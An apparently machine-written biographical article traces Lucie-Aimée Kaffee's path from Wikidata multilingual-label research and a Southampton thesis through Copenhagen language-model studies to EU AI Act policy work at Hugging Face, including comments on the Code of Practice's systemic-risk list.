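# Lucie-Aimée Kaffee: from Wikidata research to EU policy at Hugging Face

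## Wikidata software and a doctorate on languages in knowledge graphs, 2014–2021

Lucie-Aimée Kaffee is a computer scientist who has worked on multilingual data, Wikipedia and, more recently, the European Union's rules for artificial intelligence. Kaffee is best known as EU Policy Lead and Applied Researcher at Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. Kaffee started out on Wikidata's software team.

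Wikidata is a free database of structured facts, edited by volunteers and programs, that serves Wikipedia in all its languages. In September 2020, the city of Marrakesh had an article in 93 of Wikipedia's roughly 300 language editions, according to Kaffee's doctoral thesis, *Multilinguality in Knowledge Graphs* (2021). Wikidata also has an entry for the city, made up of short statements such as "Marrakesh – country – Morocco". Each statement, called a triple, links one thing to another through a named relation, called a property. A database that stores facts this way is called a knowledge graph.

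Wikidata internally identifies every item and property by a number, such as Q64 for Berlin and Q183 for Germany. People see labels, which are names that editors enter separately for each language. Wikidata therefore needs to store the fact that Marrakesh is in Morocco only once. Readers can see it in Swedish or Ukrainian if someone has supplied labels in that language for Marrakesh, "country" and Morocco.

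### The ArticlePlaceholder

Kaffee worked as a software developer on the Wikidata team at Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Wikimedia association, from 2014 to 2016, according to the career summary in Kaffee's 2023 talk *Multilinguality in Knowledge Graphs*. The project from those years that shaped Kaffee's later research was ArticlePlaceholder, an extension to MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. In the abstract of another talk, *Increasing access to free and open knowledge for speakers of underserved languages*, Kaffee says the extension pulls information from Wikidata into small Wikipedias when Wikidata has an entry on a topic but the Wikipedia has no article.

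If a reader searches a small Wikipedia for Marrakesh and it has no article on the city, the extension looks for a matching entry in Wikidata. If it finds one, it sends the reader to a page it builds on the spot, with the city's name and main properties in the reader's language. Nobody has to maintain that page, because it updates when Wikidata changes. The original version showed the facts in a table and avoided the look of a normal article, so that readers would notice that a program had made the page and that it still needed work. When Kaffee finished the thesis, 14 Wikipedias had the extension, ranging in size from Esperanto, with about 254,000 articles, to Northern Sami, with about 7,500.

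### The doctorate at Southampton

A placeholder depends on labels, and labels are missing in many languages. Kaffee studied this shortage for a doctorate at the University of Southampton, supervised by Elena Simperl. In 2016 Kaffee received a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, an EU grant for researchers in training, within WDAqua, a doctoral network on answering questions with data from the web. Kaffee was also a research fellow at TIB Hannover, a German science library with its own research team, in 2019, and an intern with Bloomberg's AI team in London in 2019/20.

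Much of the thesis grew out of joint papers, and Kaffee describes each person's contribution. Alessandro Piscopo, Pavlos Vougiouklis and Kemele Endris collaborated on the study of Wikidata, for which Kaffee did most of the data collection, analysis and evaluation. Endris and Maria-Esther Vidal, both from the Hannover team, worked with Kaffee on ranking knowledge graphs. Vougiouklis and Hady Elsahar were the main partners on text generation, where Kaffee built the multilingual dataset, analysed the results, dealt with the Wikipedia communities and conducted the interviews.

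The date of Kaffee's degree is not entirely clear. Kaffee gave it as 2020 in the 2023 talk, but the title page of the thesis is dated October 2021. The text also cites web pages that Kaffee consulted on 18 October 2021, so the finished version is from that year.

Its guiding question is how to give speakers of low-resource languages access to knowledge graphs. A low-resource language has little text or data online, however many people speak it. Kaffee counts Arabic as one, citing figures of 319 million speakers and 1.2% of web content.

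### How many things have a name, and in which language

Other researchers had already proposed ways to measure labels, some of them only as guidelines. Kaffee combined these into one framework and added measures for the people who edit the data. Most of the measures are proportions. For example, label completeness is the number of entities (the things a knowledge graph describes) with at least one label, divided by the total number of entities. Kaffee computed the same ratio for properties and for classes, the categories such as "city" that group entities. Another measure is each language's share of all labels. The framework also counts entities with labels in only one language, known in the literature as monolingual islands, which are inaccessible to anyone who does not read that language.

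Kaffee first applied the framework to the "web of data", the many datasets that institutions publish in linked, machine-readable form. The sample was the LOD Laundromat, a cleaned and merged collection of such datasets containing about 28.4 billion triples. Only 5.42% of the entities that appear as the subject of a triple had a label, compared with 80.9% of properties. Of the roughly 127 million labelled entities, 83.2% had labels in only one language. The collection covers 467 languages, but five of them account for more than half of the labels, and 19.2% of labels have no language code, so a program cannot tell which readers they are for.

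The 5.42% figure is low partly because Kaffee counted only labels attached through the standard labelling property and ignored 77 alternatives that some datasets use. But according to the thesis's counts, the standard property accounts for about four fifths of all labelling, so including the alternatives would still have left the share below 10%.

Wikidata did much better. *A Glimpse into Babel* (Kaffee and colleagues, 2017) had begun to analyse its languages, and the thesis extends that work. Wikidata requires every entry to have a label, so completeness is 100% by design. In a copy from March 2017, with 26 million entries and 134 million labels, 58% of entries had a label in only one language. English made up 11% of the labels, but eleven languages made up almost half. Chinese, which has more native speakers than any other language, had very few labels.

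Some of the coverage has little to do with readers. Swedish and Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, were among the ten best-covered languages in Wikidata. Kaffee traces this to one contributor's bot, which had filled those two Wikipedias with short articles whose titles were then imported into Wikidata as labels. Swedish drops to 20th and Cebuano falls out of the top 25 in the ranking for properties, which have no Wikipedia articles to import titles from.

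Kaffee also studied the editing history up to March 2019, which contains 64.8 million changes to labels. Of these changes, 187 bots made 52.8%, about 62,000 registered users made 46.5%, and anonymous visitors, the largest group, made under 1%. Bots tended to edit many entries in one language before switching to another, while registered users switched languages somewhat more often, which is closer to translating. Kaffee had expected people who edit in more languages to make more edits, as they do on Wikipedia, but found only a weak correlation (0.21 for registered users).

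Among the 4,120 users who had listed their languages on their profile pages, the number who knew a language correlated much more strongly, at 0.90, with the number of labels in that language. Kaffee concludes that a larger and more varied community would bring more varied data. That is plausible, but the correlation alone does not establish it, because a big Wikipedia in a given language would produce both more editors who speak it and more article titles to import as labels.

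### Choosing a knowledge graph by language

The second question was whether such measurements have a practical use. A system that answers spoken or typed questions can often draw on several knowledge graphs. If someone asks in Spanish where Bach was born, the system cannot give a useful answer from a graph that contains the fact but has no Spanish label for Germany.

Kaffee, Endris, Simperl and Vidal built a method called LINGVO to make that choice. Given a set of questions and the language of each, it finds the classes each question involves in every candidate knowledge graph. For each class it has a profile of label measures, such as how many entities have labels, in how many languages, and what share is in the question's language. It averages these measures and ranks the graphs by the result. Scoring each class separately matters because a knowledge graph may have excellent Spanish labels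 for films and hardly any for companies.

Kaffee tested LINGVO on 289 questions from a standard benchmark, using five knowledge graphs (Wikidata, DBpedia, YAGO, MusicBrainz and LinkedMDB) and three languages (English, Spanish and Hindi). Where more than one graph could answer, paid annotators who spoke the language picked the best answer, and their choices formed the reference ranking. When the questions shared a topic, such as politics or places, LINGVO came closer to this ranking than three simpler methods.

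LINGVO's advantage was smaller when the questions were randomly mixed. It led throughout on only one of three measures of agreement, and a crude version that treated each graph as a single class also did very well. The crude version always ranked DBpedia first, which fails badly for Hindi because DBpedia had no Hindi labels. These results all depend on the order of five items, so swapping one pair changes the scores a good deal.

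### Company names in Chinese

The Bloomberg internship dealt with missing labels, which ranking cannot help a system find. Wikidata had English labels for more than 145,000 companies but simplified Chinese labels for only about 5,000 of them.

Company names are hard to carry into another language because some are translated by meaning, as when Apple becomes the Chinese word for the fruit, while others are transliterated by sound, as with Google. Wikidata does not record which method a company has chosen. Kaffee proposed determining the method first, then passing the name to a model trained only for that method.

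Chinese native speakers sorted 3,056 pairs of English and Chinese names. About two thirds were mixtures or partial matches, and Kaffee set these aside, so the experiment leaves out most of the real problem. There were too few company names to train on, so the transliteration model was trained on about 61,000 names of people and the translation model on news commentary and Wikipedia titles.

The main measure was the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the output into the correct name, divided by the length of that name. The transliteration model had an error rate of 0.72 on names that people had sorted as transliterations, compared with 0.97 on all companies. The translation model had a rate of 0.71 on names sorted as translations, compared with 0.89 on all companies. Kaffee reports these differences as improvements of 34.7% and 25.4%, calculated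 by dividing each difference by the lower error rate. Dividing by the higher rate instead gives error reductions of about 26% and 20%.

In practice a program would have to do the sorting, so Kaffee trained a classifier on each company's other facts in Wikidata, reasoning that a company named after its founder, such as Toyota, probably has a transliterated name. The classifier was right 68% of the time. When it did the sorting, the error rates rose to 0.81 and 0.76, and the general translation model now did exactly as well as the specialist on the names labeled as transliterations. An error rate above 0.7 means that most of the characters needed correcting, so none of these systems was close to filling Wikidata's gaps unaided.

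Converting all the text to simplified Chinese characters was a simpler step and brought a clearer improvement. The training data had mixed simplified and traditional characters, so the model could not reliably predict which to produce. After the conversion, the transliteration model's score on people's names rose from 16.7 to 29.6 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference text.

### Opening sentences for Wikipedia

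The last study was again about the ArticlePlaceholder. Readers who are not used to data find a table of facts hard to follow, so Kaffee and colleagues set out to add a sentence at the top of the page, which a neural network would write from the Wikidata entry.

The network's encoder turns each triple into a list of numbers, and its decoder uses those lists to produce a sentence word by word. It learned from Wikidata facts paired with the first sentence of the matching Wikipedia article, always within one language, so that its sentences would follow the conventions of that language's Wikipedia rather than the English one. The network handles rare names poorly because it cannot learn words that hardly appear in its training data. Where it can, the system leaves a slot for such a name and fills it with a label from Wikidata. If no fact matches, it prints a marker for a missing word.

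Kaffee, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Wikipedia Summaries for Underserved Languages from Wikidata*, tried this in Arabic and Esperanto. They compared the output with the openings of real Wikipedia articles and with the output of two other methods. One method filled in templates, and the other used a language model, a program trained on text to predict and produce more of it. The new system scored higher than both on every automatic measure in both languages. However, such measures are based on similarity to existing text and don't show whether anyone would want the result.

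In September 2017, Kaffee asked 27 readers in each language to rate sentences for fluency from 0 to 6 and to judge whether each could belong in Wikipedia. Of the sentences, 30 were generated, 15 came from Wikipedia and 15 came from news sites, and readers were not told which were which.

| | Fluency, Arabic | Fluency, Esperanto | "Could be Wikipedia", Arabic | "Could be Wikipedia", Esperanto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
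| Generated | 4.7 | 4.5 | 77% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | 4.6 | 4.9 | 74% | 84% |
| News | 5.3 | 4.2 | 35% | 52% |

For genuine Arabic Wikipedia sentences, the thesis gives 77% in its text but 74% in its table. The Arabic news sentences were the most fluent, but most readers still thought they were wrong for Wikipedia, so readers were evidently responding to style and not just to grammar. The evidence is limited, because half of the Esperanto participants rated no more than one sentence and only three rated at least half of the set.

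The generated sentences were also meant for editors. In an earlier test, 54 editors from two language communities reused at least part of the generated sentence in 79% of cases in one language and 93% in the other. To find out why, Kaffee interviewed ten experienced editors in September 2018: four from the Arabic Wikipedia, two from the Swedish and one each from the Hebrew, Persian, Indonesian and Ukrainian. Each read a mock placeholder page about Marrakesh, then wrote a short introduction to the city with the sentence and the Wikidata facts already in the editing window. Kaffee told them where the sentence came from only at the end.

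The network generated only the Arabic sentence. For the other languages, the researchers took the opening of the real Wikipedia article and replaced up to two words with the missing-word marker to imitate the network's typical failures. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how editors handle gaps in a decent sentence, but weak evidence about machine-written text in languages other than Arabic.

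Kaffee measured reuse by adding up the lengths of all runs of three or more words that an editor had copied and dividing the total by the length of the original sentence. The average was 0.77. Eight of the ten editors passed the threshold of 0.66 for text "wholly derived" from the source, and the other two had used part of it. Editors liked that the sentence was short. One spoke of a "magical threshold" of length beyond which it would be easier to start from scratch.

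The editors also trusted the text more than it deserved. The Arabic sentence wrongly placed Marrakesh in the north of Morocco, and an editor who lives in the city translated it aloud for the interviewer without noticing the error. None of the ten editors mentioned the missing-word markers until the interviewer did, and three left the sentence unchanged in their own text, including the marker. Most assumed that the sentence came from another Wikipedia or from Wikidata. One editor found the text "so well written that I didn't even bother to verify" a detail, but that editor was working on the Hebrew sentence, which people had written.

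Kaffee later summed up the problem as "too much trust" and linked it to the page not showing editors where the text came from. In the thesis, Kaffee proposes filtering out false sentences and displaying the text's origin, but tests neither. Kaffee also describes factual errors as uncommon in summaries this short, although the only machine-written sentence in an interview study contained one.

### Scribe and the dissertation award

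Alongside the thesis, Kaffee worked on Scribe, an editing tool for the same small Wikipedias. Editors write the text themselves, while Scribe suggests sections for a new article and gathers references and key points, without relying on other Wikipedias' coverage of the subject. Kaffee lists a 2019 Wikimedia project grant for Scribe and a 2020 WikiCred grant for the part that finds references.

The thesis won the 2022 Distinguished Dissertation Award of the Semantic Web Science Association and was published as a book in 2023. By then Kaffee was a postdoctoral researcher in Copenhagen.

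## Postdoctoral research in Copenhagen and Potsdam

After the doctorate, Kaffee joined CopeNLU, Isabelle Augenstein's group at the University of Copenhagen, which studies how computers can understand language. Its subjects include fact checking and gender bias. No exact start date is on record, but Kaffee probably started between April 2021 and March 2022. Augenstein's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Kaffee as the postdoctoral researcher on a Danish grant that began in April 2021 and funded work on explaining attitudes on social media, and a paper from March 2022 gives Copenhagen as Kaffee's address.

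Kaffee seems to have moved to the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam in the first half of 2023, though the exact date is again unclear. Kaffee's slides for a talk in Dresden on 16 February 2023 still listed Copenhagen as the current post. Three papers published that December list the Potsdam institute, where Kaffee worked with the computer scientist Gerard de Melo. Kaffee, de Melo and others had submitted one of the three on 30 June. The other two have Copenhagen co-authors and funding, and belong to the earlier post.

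### What language models learn from their text

In Copenhagen, Kaffee turned from databases to language models, which are programs trained on text to predict and produce more of it. Kaffee and colleagues mostly used a type that learns by filling gaps. The training procedure hides some words in a sentence, the program predicts them, and the procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right words more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can train the model on a great deal of it. They can then train the finished model a little further on a particular task, which is called fine-tuning.

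The best-known model of this type is BERT, from 2018. Its multilingual version was trained on Wikipedia in 102 languages. The uneven coverage that Kaffee had measured in the doctorate matters here too, because the model has little text to learn from in languages where volunteers have not written much.

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested whether such models also pick up the values of the people who speak a language. They took their questions from two large surveys. One was by Geert Hofstede, who began with IBM employees and described national cultures along six dimensions such as individualism. The other was the World Values Survey, which covered 57 countries in its latest round. They rewrote each question as a sentence with a gap, for example "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is [hidden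 word]". As the model's answer, they used the log probability it gave to "important" minus the log probability it gave to "unimportant".

They did this with three multilingual models in 13 languages, including Bengali, Greek, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each language stood for one country. Finally, they compared how the models and the surveys ranked the countries, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

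The models' answers differed between languages. On the World Values Survey questions, between 42% and 51% of country pairs differed by more than chance would explain, depending on the model. But the rankings did not match the surveys, with correlations from −0.44 to 0.50, none of them statistically significant. The models also did not agree well with each other, even the two that were both trained on Wikipedia.

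The paper's abstract describes this as weak alignment, while Kaffee said in the Dresden talk that the values do not align. There is too little data to tell which is right. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate match. The method can also mislead, because a model may prefer "important" in one language since the word is more common there, regardless of what its speakers care about. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of such gap sentences can introduce bias.

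They suggest that the texts may be at fault, since the few people who edit a Wikipedia do not represent a country's population. This explanation is reasonable, but the study did not test it. The three models date from 2018 to 2020 and are far simpler than current chatbots, so the figures are weak evidence about how current chatbots behave. Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein returned to culture in a 2025 study of how people's names affect newer models' answers.

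### Keeping up with a changing Wikipedia

A model's training text also stops at some date. In *TempEL*, Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues (2023) studied how the passing of time affects entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. For example, "Johnson & Johnson" long meant a company, but from 2021 it could also mean a vaccine. The team had presented the work at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022.

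Klim Zaporojets, of Ghent University, was the lead author. The team took ten yearly snapshots of the English Wikipedia, from 2013 to 2022, and used the links editors placed in articles as the correct answers. Each year's test set had 46,765 mentions of 10,000 entries that existed throughout the decade, plus 1,450 mentions of 373 entries new that year. They left out easy cases, such as names that closely matched the entry's title. Because every year's set was the same size, differences in the scores should come from the passing of time.

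Zaporojets and colleagues tested a program built on BERT. It turned the text around a name and the description of every entry into lists of numbers, then picked the 64 entries whose numbers were closest to those for the text. They counted an answer as correct if the right entry was anywhere among the 64, which is a lenient standard. They fine-tuned a separate version on each year's data and tested every version on every year.

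Zaporojets and colleagues report in their summary that accuracy fell by up to 3.1 percentage points for existing entries and up to 17.9 points for new ones, but some versions had larger drops. The version trained on 2013 data found 91.0% of that year's new entries but only 68.8% of those from 2021.

Zaporojets and colleagues think the 3.1-point drop occurred because the task itself got harder, as Wikipedia kept growing and the 64 candidates looked more and more alike. Outdated training data was not the main cause, since the version trained on 2022 data also did worse on 2022 (76.0%) than on 2013 (79.0%).

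The larger figure, 17.9 points, is largely due to COVID-19. New entries were usually easier to match than old ones, because the training data in effect already covered most of them. When the team checked 100 by hand, about 68 were recurring events, such as the 2018 edition of a tennis tournament, and about 22 were extracts from existing articles. In the 2021 snapshot, however, COVID-19 accounted for 24% of the new entries. Versions of the program trained on other years did up to 14 points worse on those than on other new entries, and training on 2021 data narrowed the gap considerably. BERT had been trained on a Wikipedia from 2018, which contained nothing about the pandemic. Newer models are trained on later text, but their training data also stops at some date.

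### Why editors want an article deleted

When someone proposes deleting a Wikipedia article, editors debate it in public and an administrator decides. Editors are supposed to base their arguments on Wikipedia's policies, such as notability, which limits the encyclopedia to subjects of some importance. But in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023) found that 21.4% of comments in the English debates cited a policy, compared with 2.7% in the German and 2.2% in the Turkish.

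They collected comments that did cite a policy, from 2005 to 2022 (2006 to 2022 for Turkish), and trained models to predict the editor's position (keep, delete, merge or just comment) and the policy cited. One editor, for example, voted to delete an article as "blatant advertising", said that it failed the notability policy, and added, "The whole article reads like an advertisement." The researchers removed the vote and the name of the policy from the text, and the model had to predict "delete" and "notability" from the rest. The vote is easy to guess, but the policy is harder, since a reader might just as well expect a rule against advertising.

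The table shows results for models trained on only one language. Position scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of cases of each position that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that position. They range from 0 to 1, and all four positions count equally. Policy scores are the share of correct answers.

| | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 437,770 | 8,637 | 930 |
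| Policies to choose from | 94 | 48 | 33 |
| Position, predicted alone | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Position, predicted with policy | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Policy, predicted alone | 76% | 72% | 69% |
| Policy, predicted with position | 72% | 61% | 68% |
| Always guessing the commonest policy | 55% | 45% | 62% |

The policy scores are less impressive when compared with the last row. More than half of the English and Turkish comments cite notability, so a program that always predicts "notability" already does fairly well. In Turkish, the model scored only seven points higher than such a program. Training on all three languages together raised the best Turkish policy score to 74%.

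A person familiar with the English Wikipedia also tried the task on 100 comments and got 88% of the positions right but only 55% of the policies. Some of the 94 policies overlap, and some comments are very short, so a wrong answer can still be reasonable.

Kaffee and colleagues wanted a single model to predict both an editor's position and the reason for it, so that users could see the two together. This worked less well than the phrase "a high degree of accuracy" in the paper's summary suggests. Predicting both together improved results only for Turkish positions, where the test set had 202 comments, and it lowered the German score on policies by 11 points. The tool would be most useful for comments that name no policy, but the study included none, and editors who cite policies may well write differently from those who don't.

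### Misuse of language technology

While still in Copenhagen, Kaffee also asked researchers about the harm that others could do with their work. The usual term is dual use, which EU trade rules define as goods and software with both civilian and military applications. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) wrote that this definition fitted only some language technology. Their online survey ran from April to June 2022. Of the 256 participants, 48 completed it, most of them at universities and almost all in Europe or North America.

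Among those 48, 77% said that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, they most often answered that they did nothing (31.8%), followed by choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse (22.7%). Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support. The harms they named most often were manipulation, such as disinformation, followed by the oppression of marginalised groups and surveillance. Translation and multilingual work, Kaffee's own field, scored 3.3 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse, about the middle of the list.

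The survey also included a draft definition of dual use. Although 56% agreed with it, most respondents found it too vague. Kaffee and colleagues then settled on "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". Because this definition depends on intent, it excludes a translation program that reproduces gender stereotypes by accident, as well as a tool whose main purpose is already harmful.

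The paper also separates violence from "sanction", meaning force that those in power regard as justified, and counts only violence as harm. Surveillance that a government has authorised could then count as sanction, yet the checklist that comes with the definition asks about surveillance by public bodies.

That checklist has eight questions for researchers to answer when they plan or publish a project:

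- Did you state the intended use of what you made?
- Could companies or public institutions use it for surveillance?
- Could it have military uses?
- Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
- Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example through disinformation?
- Did you use your institution's resources, or others, to limit misuse?
- Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse?
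- Did its ethics board review and approve the work for dual use?

For a general-purpose language model, the answer to all four "could" questions is yes, so those questions alone would do little to distinguish risky projects from safe ones. The last three questions may be more useful because they show where an institution offers no help. Kaffee and colleagues call the checklist a starting point.

The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Four in five participants did not finish, and those who did were probably more interested in misuse than their colleagues, although one commented, "Please don't ruin science." With 48 people, each answer moves a percentage by about two points, and some of the vulnerability scores may be based on as few as three answers. The survey also recorded what researchers said they did and feared, not how often people misuse their work.

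*Thorny Roses* also touches on EU policy, which Kaffee later worked on. It cites the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft law, as requiring makers of large language models to describe foreseeable misuse.

### Words without a translation

In Potsdam Kaffee went back to knowledge graphs. *Multilingual Knowledge Graphs and Low-Resource Languages* (2023) reviews research on how such databases serve languages with little data. Kaffee wrote it with Russa Biswas and Gerard de Melo, also in Potsdam, C. Maria Keet in Cape Town and Edlira Kalemi Vakaj in Birmingham. They begin by noting that the world has more than 7,000 languages, while Amazon's Alexa supported only 8 at the time and Google Home 16.

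Wikidata gives each thing a single numbered entry, which is one of two main ways to handle several languages. DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, uses the other, with a separate entry for each language and links between them. DBpedia's identifiers contain readable names, which people find convenient, but identifiers should stay the same even when names change. Wikidata's numbers avoid that problem and favour no language.

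Both designs have difficulty when a concept in one language has no exact match in another. In French, a river that reaches the sea is a *fleuve* and one that joins another river is a *rivière*, while English uses "river" for both. IsiZulu uses a phrase for a pet, *isilwane sasekhaya* ("an animal of the home"), but has a single word, *ingcula*, for a small bladed hunting spear, which English has no single word for. A common solution is to create separate entries for concepts that don't match and record how they are related.

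These examples complicate the measurements in Kaffee's thesis, which treated a missing label as a gap in the data. An editor could add some missing labels in a minute, but others are missing because the language has no such word, and counting labels doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Kaffee and colleagues argue that knowledge graphs could help where there is too little text to train a good language model, because a program can produce sentences in many languages from one set of facts. But languages that lack text also tend to be poorly covered in knowledge graphs. Wikidata, for example, had begun to store words and their grammatical forms, but only a few languages had significant coverage. They admit that this data cannot yet make up for missing text, but they want people to keep building it.

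## EU policy work at Hugging Face from 2024

Kaffee then joined Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, a website for sharing models and datasets. The move was probably in 2024, since papers from December 2023 still gave Potsdam as Kaffee's address. Kaffee's Hugging Face profile lists activity in the company's policy documents from about October 2024, along with an article by Kaffee about a Berlin panel on open source and AI auditing.

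*Public Policy at Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2024) describes policy as work for researchers, engineers and lawyers across the company. At many other technology companies, it belongs to the communications or public affairs department. Irene Solaiman, the head of global policy, previously led research on bias and social impact at OpenAI, according to Aspen Digital's *Irene Solaiman*. Yacine Jernite leads the machine learning and society team and, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*, has a doctorate in language modelling and medical uses of machine learning. Kaffee's other policy colleagues have included Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist, the researcher Avijit Ghosh, and Bruna Trevelin, who co-wrote much of the EU material.

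The policy half of Kaffee's job is largely commenting on draft rules, writing guides for developers and explaining the technology to officials. Kaffee has also contributed to the online magazine Tech Policy Press, whose page *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee* lists the AI Act and digital sovereignty as the main topics. The research half of the job includes a benchmark for how chatbots behave as companions.

In a February 2025 Hugging Face post, Kaffee discussed a new EU requirement that organisations using AI make sure their staff understand it. Kaffee recalled once having to justify using a neural network to write just one sentence, and now having to tell people that AI does not know everything. Kaffee wanted companies to treat the requirement as more than a formality and to teach people to recognise a model's biases and limits.

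### What an open-source developer has to do

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and another for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and developers build them into AI systems.

The Act places its strictest duties for models on those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), which Kaffee wrote with Trevelin and Jernite, cites a Stanford count of eight such models in August 2024. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the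 number at 25 by February 2025.

The December 2024 guide is for developers below that line, who make most of what is on the Hub. A longer guide followed in August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Cailean Osborne, Maximilian Gahntz, Kaffee, Trevelin, Brigitte Tousignant and Jernite wrote it as a collaboration between Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation. Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025) presents it as a publication of the three organisations, but a note at the end says that the views are the authors' own.

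A Canadian company that trains a language model with 10²⁴ operations and puts it on the Hub for anyone to download could use *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee and colleagues, 2025) to work out its obligations. The model is above 10²³ operations, the level from which the European Commission generally treats a text-generating model as general-purpose, and well below 10²⁵. The company's location doesn't matter if it supplies the model in the EU, and neither does the price if the release is part of its business. A hobbyist would probably not be covered, although the meaning of "commercial activity" is still unsettled. Models made only for scientific research are exempt.

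To get the open-source exemptions, the company must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. It must also publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, with information on the model's design and use. It can't make money from the model, and it loses the exemptions if it bans commercial use or requires users to hand over personal data.

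| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
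| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Canadian company therefore has two duties. One is to summarize its training data in an official template, with full details of public datasets but only a general description of private ones.

Copyright takes more work because EU law lets developers copy material for data mining unless the owner has opted out, so the company has to find and respect the opt-outs. In December 2024, Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite suggested starting with robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may collect from a website, but acknowledged that how owners should express an opt-out was still unsettled. By August 2025 there was more official advice, which included staying out of pages behind paywalls, avoiding websites on EU lists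 of copyright infringers, taking technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected text, and naming a contact for complaints.

Anyone else who fine-tunes the model takes on duties of their own only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation, which here is about 3.3 × 10²³ operations. The earlier guide had said only that fine-tuned models must comply too. Most people who adapt models on the Hub use far less computation than that, so they would not take on these duties.

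If the company turned its model into a public chatbot, it would also have to tell users that they were talking to a machine, unless that was obvious, and mark generated content in a form that software can read. An open-source licence does not remove these duties.

### Comments on the Code of Practice

Much of the official advice in the August 2025 guide comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document that sets out how makers of general-purpose models can show compliance with the Act. Companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on three drafts before the final version. Hugging Face responded to the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024) and to the third in *EU AI Act* (2025).

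Kaffee's profile lists both articles as joint work, the first with Jernite and the second with one unnamed colleague. The first also draws on a formal response that Trevelin co-wrote. Both articles were written on behalf of the company, so they reflect a position Kaffee helped set out, but not necessarily what Kaffee would have written alone.

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination, loss of control over AI, and the automated use of AI in research. Hugging Face objected that this list mostly followed the safety policies of a few large developers. It thought the most likely large-scale harm was accidental, from companies rushing immature AI into important services. Its examples included faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the one that followed the failure at the security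 company CrowdStrike, and the combined effect on particular groups when several AI-supported services fail them.

It proposed grouping risks by how the harm would come about. Its list included careless deployment, the exposure of personal data at scale, and the use of AI to make existing abuse much easier, for instance by helping hackers search huge amounts of leaked data for passwords. It also proposed that people outside the companies direct the research into risks, perhaps through the scientific panel of the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. Developers would supply the information and apply the findings.

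By the third draft, in March 2025, the main list was down to four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; "harmful manipulation"; and loss of control. Hugging Face accepted cyberattacks as concrete and measurable but wanted the other three moved to a secondary list, at least until the Code's next review in two years. On weapons, it cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the models of the time. On manipulation, it said there was no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in online misinformation, and that the draft let developers define both "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

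These objections were based on the argument that a developer cannot show it has dealt with a risk properly if scientists haven't agreed how to measure it. A large company can still produce a long report on something roughly related, but a small open-source team that depends on shared methods has none to use. The drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face replied that smaller teams were increasingly building models as good as the best.

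Hugging Face also welcomed clearer explanations of how developers decide whether to release a model, stronger standards of evidence, and a plan for regular updates to the Code. But it was disappointed that the third draft made information about energy use, some evaluations and the handling of personal data available only to the authorities. It wanted much more of this to be public, since companies that build on a model need to know where they can safely use it. The draft also no longer encouraged larger companies to share their evaluation results.

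Other open-source groups were instead worried mainly about a requirement in earlier drafts that developers have a policy forbidding certain uses of a model. This conflicts with the freedom that open-source licences guarantee. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, the third draft made such policies optional after the organisation and its allies wrote to the drafters.

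### The final Code and the July 2026 intrusion

There is a good case for keeping the three disputed risks, because the AI Act mentions them in recital 110, part of the explanatory text before its articles. The recital names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, problems of control, and disinformation. In its December comments, Hugging Face cited the same recital for major accidents and disruption to critical services, but did not mention that it also covers weapons and control.

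A lack of agreed tests is also weak evidence that a risk is small. It may be a reason to require the companies with the most advanced models to help develop tests, particularly for harms that would be very hard to reverse. The study on biological risk covered the models of its day, but the Code was also meant to cover later ones. Kaffee's own survey in *Thorny Roses* had few respondents, but they had named manipulation more often than any other harm.

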